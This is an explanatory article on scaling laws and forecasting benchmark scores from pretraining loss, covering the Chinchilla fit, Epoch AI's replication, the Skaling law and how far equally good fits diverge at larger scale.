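# Forecasting benchmark performance from pretraining loss

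## Pretraining loss, benchmarks and the two-step forecast

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a developer adjusts the network to better predict the text in a very large collection of documents. The pretraining loss measures how poorly the network predicts text that the developer kept out of training. This loss falls predictably as models grow and train on more text, so a developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a larger model before training it. A second curve converts that estimate into an expected score on a benchmark, a standard test of an ability such as arithmetic or programming.

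Developers make these forecasts because their largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. OpenAI found extensive tuning infeasible at the size of GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so it predicted the model's final loss from models trained by the same methods with "at most 10,000x less compute". Researchers call the underlying formulas scaling laws. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes them as shaping architecture decisions and the allocation of computing budgets at the leading laboratories. People outside the laboratories can use scaling laws to estimate when a capability will arrive, which requires working out what score a given amount of computing produces and guessing when someone will use that much.

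### Tokens and cross-entropy

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a document begins "The dog chased" and continues with "the black cat", and suppose each of these words is one token. The model gave "the" a probability of 1/2, then "black" 1/8, then "cat" 1/4. With natural logarithms the three losses are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39, and their average is 1.39. The same average over a large body of T held-out tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

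L = −(1/T) Σ ln q(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where q is the model's probability. The unit is the nat. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the loss in the example is exactly 2 bits per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. It comes to 4 in the example, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has a perplexity of 128,256 and a loss of 11.8 nats.

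A loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If another tokenizer cut "black" into two pieces, and the model gave the whole word the same probability as before, the total would still be 6 bits, but over four tokens the average would drop from 2 bits to 1.5. Researchers avoid this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes. The three words with their leading spaces take up 14 bytes, so the loss is 0.43 bits per byte under either tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the general conversion:

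bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2

Converting loss per token to bits per byte can make a large difference when models use different vocabularies. In *Parameter Golf* (2026), tokens average about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. A loss of 2.5 nats per token is therefore 1.50 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.97 with the larger one.

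Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although it is often described as independent of it. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary lowers tokens per byte and raises bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. This matters little within a scaling ladder (a series of models of increasing size that one developer trains by one recipe), because the models share a tokenizer, but it matters more when a forecaster pools models from several developers.

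### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because writers could have continued most sentences in more than one way. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token, given the text so far, and q the model's. The expected loss then splits exactly into two parts:

Σ p ln(1/q) = Σ p ln(1/p) + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

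The same loss can come from entropy or from divergence. If a document reports the toss of a fair coin, a perfect model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain that "they" are the councilmen, so the entropy is zero. A model that divides its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators also has a loss of 0.69 nats, but all of it is divergence, which a better model could remove.

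The loss alone does not distinguish these cases. As Arora and Goyal point out, distinguishing them requires knowing the true probabilities, and a corpus records only which word the writer chose. Forecasters therefore estimate the split from how the loss changes with scale.

### Parameters, training tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the network processes in training. C is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

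Studies count N differently. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without them. The later Chinchilla study counted every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. The difference is considerable for a small model, since embeddings can be a large share of its parameters.

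Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs.

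The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. *CWM* (2025) gives the FLOPs per token for attention as 6 × sequence length × network width × number of layers. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, part of an open scaling ladder named Delphi, has 6.70 billion parameters and trained on 6.96 billion tokens. For this model, the rule gives 2.80 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the stated compute budget is 3 × 10²⁰. Adding attention with the *CWM* formula brings the total to 2.99 × 10²⁰.

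For a fixed amount of compute C, a developer can trade parameters N against training tokens D. Halving N and doubling D uses about the same compute but generally changes the loss, so anyone forecasting loss from compute alone has to assume a rule for choosing N and D.

### Power laws on logarithmic axes

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N, with an exponent of −0.076, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

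A straight line of this kind keeps falling towards zero loss, so it eventually drops below any positive floor, including the entropy of text. Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected the trend to flatten at some point. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law plus a constant, here written for compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

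They called the constant E the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss. The Chinchilla formula also has a constant E, with separate terms for N and D.

An invented example shows the effect of the constant E. Suppose E is 1.7 nats and the reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so α is about 0.30. The last column extends the straight line that a forecaster would draw through the first two losses on logarithmic axes.

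| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Loss minus 1.7 | Straight line through the first two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.700 | 1.000 | 2.70 |
| 10²¹ | 2.200 | 0.500 | 2.20 |
| 10²² | 1.950 | 0.250 | 1.79 |
| 10²³ | 1.825 | 0.125 | 1.46 |

The total loss bends away from the line, and by 10²³ FLOPs the line has dropped below the irreducible loss. Subtracting 1.7 from the total loss straightens the curve. Subtracting too little, such as 1.5, leaves it flattening out, while subtracting 1.8 makes it bend downward. A forecaster therefore looks for the value of E that makes the curve straightest, though several values may work about equally well over a short range of small models.

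E is a constant chosen to fit a curve, so it need not equal the entropy of text. Henighan and colleagues interpreted E as that entropy and the reducible loss as the divergence, on the stated assumption that an infinitely large network with unlimited data could reproduce the data's distribution exactly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a fitted constant that differed from its expected value in another kind of network, trained to reconstruct its own input. A large enough network of this kind can do so perfectly, so the researchers expected a constant of zero, but the fit was substantially worse without a nonzero constant.

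### Benchmark accuracy and chance

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Many are multiple-choice, such as MMLU, which contains exam questions from 57 subjects. Evaluation software usually appends each option to the question and computes the probability that the model gives to that option, rather than having the model write an answer. The question is marked correct if the right option has the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of questions marked correct.

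Random guessing among K options gives an average accuracy of 1/K, or 25% with four options. Chance accuracy is close to zero on tests that require a written solution, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K or the programming tasks of HumanEval. An accuracy of 40% is therefore further above chance on some tests than on others. *MuseBench* (2026) rescales accuracy as (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. With four options, 40% becomes 0.2.

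A model with no knowledge need not score exactly 1/K. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated that an untrained model scores 22.95% on MMLU, because the software breaks ties in favour of the first option, which is correct that often.

Scores also depend on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) defines few-shot testing as putting several solved examples in the prompt before the question. One-shot testing gives one example, and zero-shot testing gives only an instruction. The model's parameters stay the same in all three. Because the examples can change the score, a forecaster has to use the same number of them for every model in a fit.

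### From small models to a predicted score

The two-step forecast is a chain:

small models → fitted loss curve → predicted loss → fitted score curve → predicted score

Forecasters predict loss first because small models score near chance on difficult benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, while the loss of the same models already improves steadily. The scaling law for loss and the curve that converts loss to a score can also be fitted to different models. Marin Community fits the scaling law to its own ladder and the score curve to a pool of models from elsewhere.

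The score curve is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ that rises from 0 to 1. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the common form:

score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − L₀)) + c

Here c is the score at high loss, typically near chance, a is the distance from c to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and b sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. L may be the loss on general text or the task loss, which covers only the benchmark's correct answers. Continuing the invented example, a four-option test with c = 0.25, a = 0.70, L₀ = 2.0 and b = −5 would have scores of 27%, 44%, 64% and 74% at the four losses in the table.

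Error can enter at every stage. If the learning rate suits some sizes of small model better than others, the fitted curve reflects tuning as well as scale. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that curves that fit the small models almost equally well can diverge widely at larger scale. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that even when the form of the curve is right, uncertainty about its exponent widens the range of the forecast with each further tenfold increase in scale.

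The second step assumes that models with equal loss have roughly equal scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found this to hold across model sizes and even randomized architectures, provided the composition of the training data stayed the same. A developer who changes the data for the large run can't rely on this result. The forecaster must also guess the shape of the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports relationships between loss and capability that were not always predictable or even monotonic, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which scores get worse with scale, which no rising sigmoid can fit. The forecast applies to the model as it leaves pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training to follow instructions can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

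Errors in the first step carry over into the second, and they matter most for forecasting a date. If the irreducible loss in the example is really 1.75 nats and the forecaster took it to be 1.70, the loss at 10²³ FLOPs is 1.875, and the model scores 71% instead of the forecast 74%. A developer planning a run may be able to tolerate this error. But reaching 74% takes about 5.5 times as much compute, because the loss curve is so flat at that point, and anyone who had converted 10²³ FLOPs into a year would have to wait until someone could pay for the extra compute.

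## Fitting the irreducible and reducible parts of the loss

Most forecasters start from a scaling law with five coefficients. One is the irreducible loss E, two describe the loss from having too few parameters, and two describe the loss from having too few training tokens. The earliest scaling laws for language models did not include E.

### Power laws with and without a constant

Besides their power law for parameters, Kaplan and colleagues fitted one for tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and one for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 provided the developer chose the model size and batch size well. For runs short of both parameters and tokens, they combined two of the laws:

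L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

Here α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens, and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants that depend on the tokenizer. The formula reduces to the power law in N when tokens are unlimited, and to the power law in D when parameters are unlimited. The loss falls to zero when both are unlimited.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws contradict each other at larger scale. They had found that, in compute-efficient training, the number of tokens D grows only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. The law for tokens then allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but the law for compute predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two predictions cross at roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs and 1.7 nats per token. Past that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the token law allows, so it has to fail there or earlier. They conjectured that the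 crossing might roughly mark the entropy of text, and warned that its position could shift by an order of magnitude either way.

Henighan and colleagues added the constant and interpreted it as entropy, estimating it for images, video and mathematics problems. They could check some of these estimates because they fitted one law to model size and another to compute. The two constants agreed closely for images of 8 by 8 pixels (3.12 and 3.13 nats per token) but differed by a factor of two for mathematics (0.28 and 0.14). For language they kept a plain power law, because they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy even from the losses of the largest GPT-3 models.

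### The Chinchilla fit

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated a constant for language with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The term in N is the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters. The term in D is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Researchers usually name the formula after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.

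They first trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. In some runs they fixed the model size and trained for four different lengths. In others they fixed the compute at one of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and varied the model size. The model size N and the number of training tokens D therefore varied separately, which is necessary to separate their effects in a fit. They recorded a smoothed training loss, which is a fair estimate of the loss on new text because no model completed a full pass through the dataset.

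The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also affects the measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold over the planned length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned to stop there. This made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it is. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, it contributed to Kaplan's advice to use a tenfold increase in compute for 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's results favoured increasing both by the same factor.

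The next step is to choose the five coefficients. For each run, Hoffmann and colleagues took the residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. Logarithms make this a proportional error, so r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. They then added up a penalty called the Huber loss:

penalty = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) otherwise

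They set δ to 0.001, so the penalty grows with the square of the error up to 0.1% and linearly beyond that, which keeps a few outlier runs from dominating the fit. With a larger δ, the curve overfit the low-compute runs and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

To minimize the penalty they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves the coefficients downhill step by step and estimates the curvature from its recent steps. It adjusted the logarithms of A, B and E, so these could never become negative. Such an algorithm can settle in a local minimum, so they started it from every point on a grid of values for the five coefficients, 4,500 points in all, and kept the best fit. The result was:

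L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Gopher's reducible loss was 0.30 nats, of which 0.25 came from its limited training data. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data. It is weaker evidence for the formula's coefficients, since many other values would also have predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla, and these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

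### How the reducible loss falls with compute

A forecaster who knows only the compute C needs a formula without N and D. With C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss R depends on N alone:

R = A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because the same compute now pays for fewer tokens. R is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives:

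α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best allocation, then, the two terms keep the same ratio at every level of compute. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these into A/N^α and B/D^β makes both terms fall at the same rate:

R ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces the 6 in C = 6ND with an arbitrary constant in the same derivation. The constant affects the size of R but not the exponent.

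With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The exponent is smaller than either α or β because the extra compute is split between parameters and tokens. The derivation assumes that the developer always picks the best allocation. If the developer keeps a fixed number of tokens per parameter, one term falls as C^(−α/2) and the other as C^(−β/2), so the reducible loss follows a single power law only when α and β are equal.

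### Epoch AI's replication

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best allocation in three ways, and the formula gave the odd result. For Gopher's compute it recommended about 40 billion parameters, while the method based on whole training curves recommended 67 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and did not have the original data. They recovered 245 runs from a published chart, reading N and C from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour, to within about 0.01 nats. They set aside five runs with unusually high losses, which had very few tokens per parameter, and repeated the fit on the other 240:

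L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error is 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. For B it is 1,293, more than half of the estimate.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original numbers. The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the term in D about 13% too large. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second fault, which was in the optimization. They had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made its value so small that L-BFGS stopped before reaching the minimum.

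Rounding the coefficients caused most of the poor fit. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, was 562 for the printed coefficients, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for Epoch AI's. The remaining gap of 42 between the unrounded coefficients and Epoch AI's is far too large to be due to chance.

The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow 80% confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that relates the best N to compute. They refitted random subsets of the runs to get the interval, but each refit also stopped early and barely moved from its starting point. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval is roughly 50 times wider.

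The new coefficients still depend on choices made in the fit. Including the five unusual runs raises E to 1.89 and β to 0.45. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted 217 of the recovered runs and got values of E from 1.83 to 1.91, depending on how they penalized errors.

### One model under two sets of coefficients

The table applies both formulas to a model of Chinchilla's size, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. The middle column uses Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded coefficients. Losses are in nats per token.

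| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 88 times | 49 times |
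| Best N for this compute | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best D for this compute | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The printed and new coefficients give total losses within 2% of each other, but the reducible loss is 0.25 nats with the printed coefficients and 0.16 with the new ones. Almost all of this difference comes from the token term, and a higher irreducible loss, E, in the new fit offsets it. A fit can therefore predict the total loss well and still split it wrongly between the irreducible and reducible parts.

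The exponents determine how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss. Halving A/N^α takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving B/D^β takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. With the printed exponents, these factors are 7.7 and 11.9, so compute increases by a factor of 91. With Epoch AI's exponents, they are 7.3 and 6.7, so compute increases by a factor of 49.

The two forecasts also diverge as compute grows. With 91 times Chinchilla's compute, the printed formula gives a loss of 1.81 nats and Epoch AI's gives about 1.89. No model could reach 1.81 under Epoch AI's formula, because that is below the formula's irreducible loss, E.

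Epoch AI's coefficients remove the old disagreement about allocation. Under them, the optimum for this compute is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

### Parabolas through equal-compute runs

Many developers use another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which avoids fitting all five coefficients at once. They train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, fit a parabola to the loss against log N, and take its lowest point as their estimate of the best N for that budget. They then fit a straight line to these estimates on logarithmic axes and extend it to estimate the best N for a much larger run. The method doesn't estimate E, but developers often use it to choose the N and D for which a forecaster needs a predicted loss. Meta used it for Llama 3, and DeepSeek used it for its early language models.

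Czech and colleagues showed that the method is biased even when the data has no noise. They fitted parabolas to losses generated from a known formula. When α and β are equal, the true curve is symmetric around its lowest point and the method finds that point exactly. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum by the same factor at every budget. The final line then has the right slope but is too high or too low.

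This error is small for the printed Chinchilla coefficients. With models from one sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, extrapolating to 10²⁴ FLOPs underestimates the best number of tokens by 5%. The error is 23% when one exponent is three times the other.

Poorly centred experiments add to the bias. A developer has to guess the best model size before training, and may train mostly models that are too small or mostly models that are too large. Missing by the same factor at every budget changes only the height of the fitted line, but if that factor drifts as the budget grows, the slope is wrong too and the error increases with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues saw signs of off-centre and drifting samples in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

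For Llama 3, they read the individual runs from Meta's chart and reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537. At the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, fitting parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than fitting the Chinchilla formula directly. They estimated that training at that allocation would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Once they removed off-centre points and compute budgets whose curves were nearly flat, the two methods agreed closely.

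The bias matters less for a loss forecast than for the budget. With a compute exponent between 0.15 and 0.18, wasting 6.5% of the compute raises the reducible loss by only about 1%, because the loss changes slowly near the best allocation.

Czech and colleagues also made the direct fit easier. Once α and β are fixed, E, A and B enter the formula linearly, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. The optimizer then searches over two parameters instead of five. In the five-parameter search, the error is so much less sensitive to A and B than to the exponents that an optimizer can meet its stopping rule before it has found good values for A and B. In one of their examples, the error surface curved about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as much in its most curved direction as in its least curved. Searching over the exponents alone reduced this ratio to about 11.

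### The Skaling law

Improving the fitting method helps only if the formula has the right functional form. In the Chinchilla formula, extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. With Epoch AI's coefficients, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats whether the model has 100 million parameters or 10 billion.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested the assumption that the effects of N and D simply add up in *Skaling* (2026). If it holds, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere, whatever the exponents. They estimated this derivative without assuming any scaling law, by fitting a small polynomial to the losses of neighbouring runs around each training run and taking the coefficient of the product of the two variables. The derivative differed from zero across the whole grid and was mostly negative, which means that extra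 tokens usually help a large model more than a small one.

Their Skaling law adds one exponent, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative is negative, as in the data, and the predicted loss still falls whenever N or D rises. Adding a separate term for the product of N and D would work less well, because its coefficient would have to be negative to match the data, and the formula could then predict a higher loss for a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues introduced the outer exponent in a combined formula that had no E.

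Videau and colleagues compared the Skaling law with the Chinchilla formula and with Farseer, a law with nine coefficients that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. In Farseer, both the size of the data term and its exponent depend on N. They used 404 runs released with Farseer and 134 of Meta's own, and held out the largest runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
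|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer data, larger N | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| Farseer data, larger D | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Farseer data, larger N and D | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Meta data, larger N | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Meta data, larger D | 1.44 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Meta data, larger N and D | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |

On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 5.17% is 0.10 nats, about two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss by Epoch AI's coefficients. The Skaling law also needed less data. Videau and colleagues fitted only small models and short runs, using about a tenth of the compute on the Farseer data and a fifth on Meta's. On the largest Meta runs, the Skaling law's error was then 1.15%, against 14.63% for the Chinchilla formula. Farseer's poor results may be partly due to the difficulty of fitting nine coefficients, although the team also tried Farseer's own fitting procedure.

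The case for the new formula is weaker for runs that are larger in both N and D, which matter most to a forecaster. The Farseer data had only seven such runs and Meta's had three, and the Skaling law hardly helped on the Farseer runs. Part of the Chinchilla formula's error came from the estimate of E rather than from the missing interaction. Videau and colleagues removed E from the fit by fitting the difference in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and then recovered E from what was left over. This cut the Chinchilla formula's error on the seven large Farseer runs from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the Skaling law's error with either fitting method. On Meta's three runs the error fell only to 3.67%, so the shape of the formula does seem to be at fault there.

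On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that training recipes partly explain why the interaction is stronger in some datasets, since poorly tuned runs can hide it.

A developer who has already chosen a number of tokens per parameter may not need either formula. In another test on the Farseer data, Videau and colleagues grouped runs by this ratio and predicted the loss of the runs that used the most compute from those that used less. For ratios of 10 to 40, a power law in compute plus a constant, fitted separately to each ratio, had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the Skaling law and 3.47% for the Chinchilla formula.

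The choice of formula also changes the estimate of E. On Meta's runs, E was 1.75 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with the Skaling law, so a model with a total loss of 2.2 nats would have a reducible loss of 0.45 or 1.06 nats, respectively. The reducible loss also falls more slowly under the Skaling law. Raising the sum to the power k does not change the best allocation, so the compute exponent becomes kαβ/(α+β), which is about 0.10 on these runs, compared with 0.16 for the Chinchilla formula. On the Farseer data, the Skaling law's E was only 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from this that the loss could fall almost to zero, because a lower k and a higher E both flatten the curve, and none of their runs was large enough to show where the loss stops falling.

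## How certain the fit is, and how well it forecasts the loss of larger models

The simplest scaling law, L = E + A × C^(−α), has only three coefficients but is ambiguous in the same way as the Skaling law. Several combinations of E, the amplitude A and the exponent α can fit the small models' losses almost equally well but predict different losses for a large model.

### How the coefficients trade off

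Take a level of compute C₀ in the middle of a scaling ladder. Let R be the reducible loss there, and let x = ln(C/C₀). The scaling law becomes L = E + R × e^(−αx), and for small x this is approximately:

L ≈ (E + R) − αR × x + ½α²R × x²

The ladder determines the curve's height, E + R, and its slope, αR, quite precisely. But if E rises, R falls by the same amount and α rises enough to keep αR constant, the height and slope stay the same, and only the curvature, α²R, distinguishes the new law from the old one. If R falls by 10%, the curvature rises by 11%, and on a short ladder a little noise in the losses can hide that difference.

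The table uses the earlier invented example, in which E is 1.70 nats and the reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The ladder in this example runs from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. The other two laws give the same losses as the original at both ends, 2.70 and 1.95 nats, and stay within 0.7% of it in between.

| E | α | A | Loss at 10²¹ FLOPs | Loss at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | FLOPs needed for a loss of 1.76 |
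|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 0.27 | 2.9 × 10⁵ | 2.211 | 1.714 | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| 1.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.200 | 1.745 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.75 | 0.34 | 5.6 × 10⁶ | 2.186 | 1.779 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |

Of the fitted parameters, the amplitude A varies the most, by a factor of 19. A is the reducible loss extrapolated back to a single FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude below the ladder, so a small change in the exponent changes it greatly. This is also why the standard error of B in Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla runs was more than half of the estimate. The last column varies by a factor of 175 because 1.76 nats is close to the floor of one law and well above the floor of another.

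Leaving out the constant sets E to zero. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against the number of parameters, with and without a constant, for six models from Pythia, an open family in which every size trained on 300 billion tokens. Dropping the constant cut the exponent nearly in half and raised the squared error almost tenfold. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, even though an extra coefficient always improves a fit, particularly with only six points. The Pythia losses are therefore good evidence against an E of zero, which is much easier to rule out than a value slightly too high or too low.

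A forecaster who subtracts E from the losses and fits a straight line to the remainder needs a very accurate E, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, but usually doesn't have one before fitting the curve. Errors in E matter most for the largest models, which have the least reducible loss. In the invented example, an error of 0.05 nats in E is 5% of the reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 40% at 10²³.

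Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the recovered Chinchilla runs with a separate curve in training tokens for each model size. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the squared error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. They conclude that letting the exponent vary with model size is more accurate. This agrees with the Skaling evidence that the effects of parameters and tokens do not simply add up. Some of the spread in exponents could come from the trade-off with E, though, since each curve had its own constant and relatively few runs to determine it.

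### Equally good fits on real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far such fits diverge on four published ladders: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 Llama 3 runs, 81 runs from Marin Community's Delphi, and 149 runs from Apple with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each ladder by the usual method, starting the optimizer from 3,125 points. They then searched for other coefficients with no higher fitting error, and kept the two curves that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

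Both curves are at least as good, by the usual criterion, as the one a forecaster would have reported. But the compute they imply for the same target loss differs by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

Part of this range comes from poor optimization. The usual method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, so a better optimizer would eliminate some of the rival curves. Adding starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

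The rest of the range comes from the data, so no optimizer can remove it. To isolate this part, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs from a curve whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, and added 2% noise. Two fits of the three-coefficient law had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other, but at 300 times the largest compute, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. They designed the curve so that several laws would fit it well, so the result shows how large the ambiguity can get, not its usual size.

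The factors of 14 to 146 compare the two most extreme curves that pass a threshold, without estimating how probable each curve is, so they are not confidence intervals either. The losses for Chinchilla and Llama 3 also contain some error from being read off published charts.

### A certified range of predictions

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose that forecasters replace the single curve with the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits, and prove that no such fit lies outside it. Their algorithm uses branch and bound, a technique for ruling out whole regions of possible coefficients at once. It starts by rewriting the scaling law:

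L = E + R₁ × r^s, where s = ln(C/C₁)

C₁ is the compute of the smallest run, and R₁ is that run's reducible loss. The third coefficient, r = e^(−α), is the share of the reducible loss that remains when compute grows by a factor of e. Since s is never negative on the ladder, raising E, R₁ or r never lowers the predicted loss of any run.

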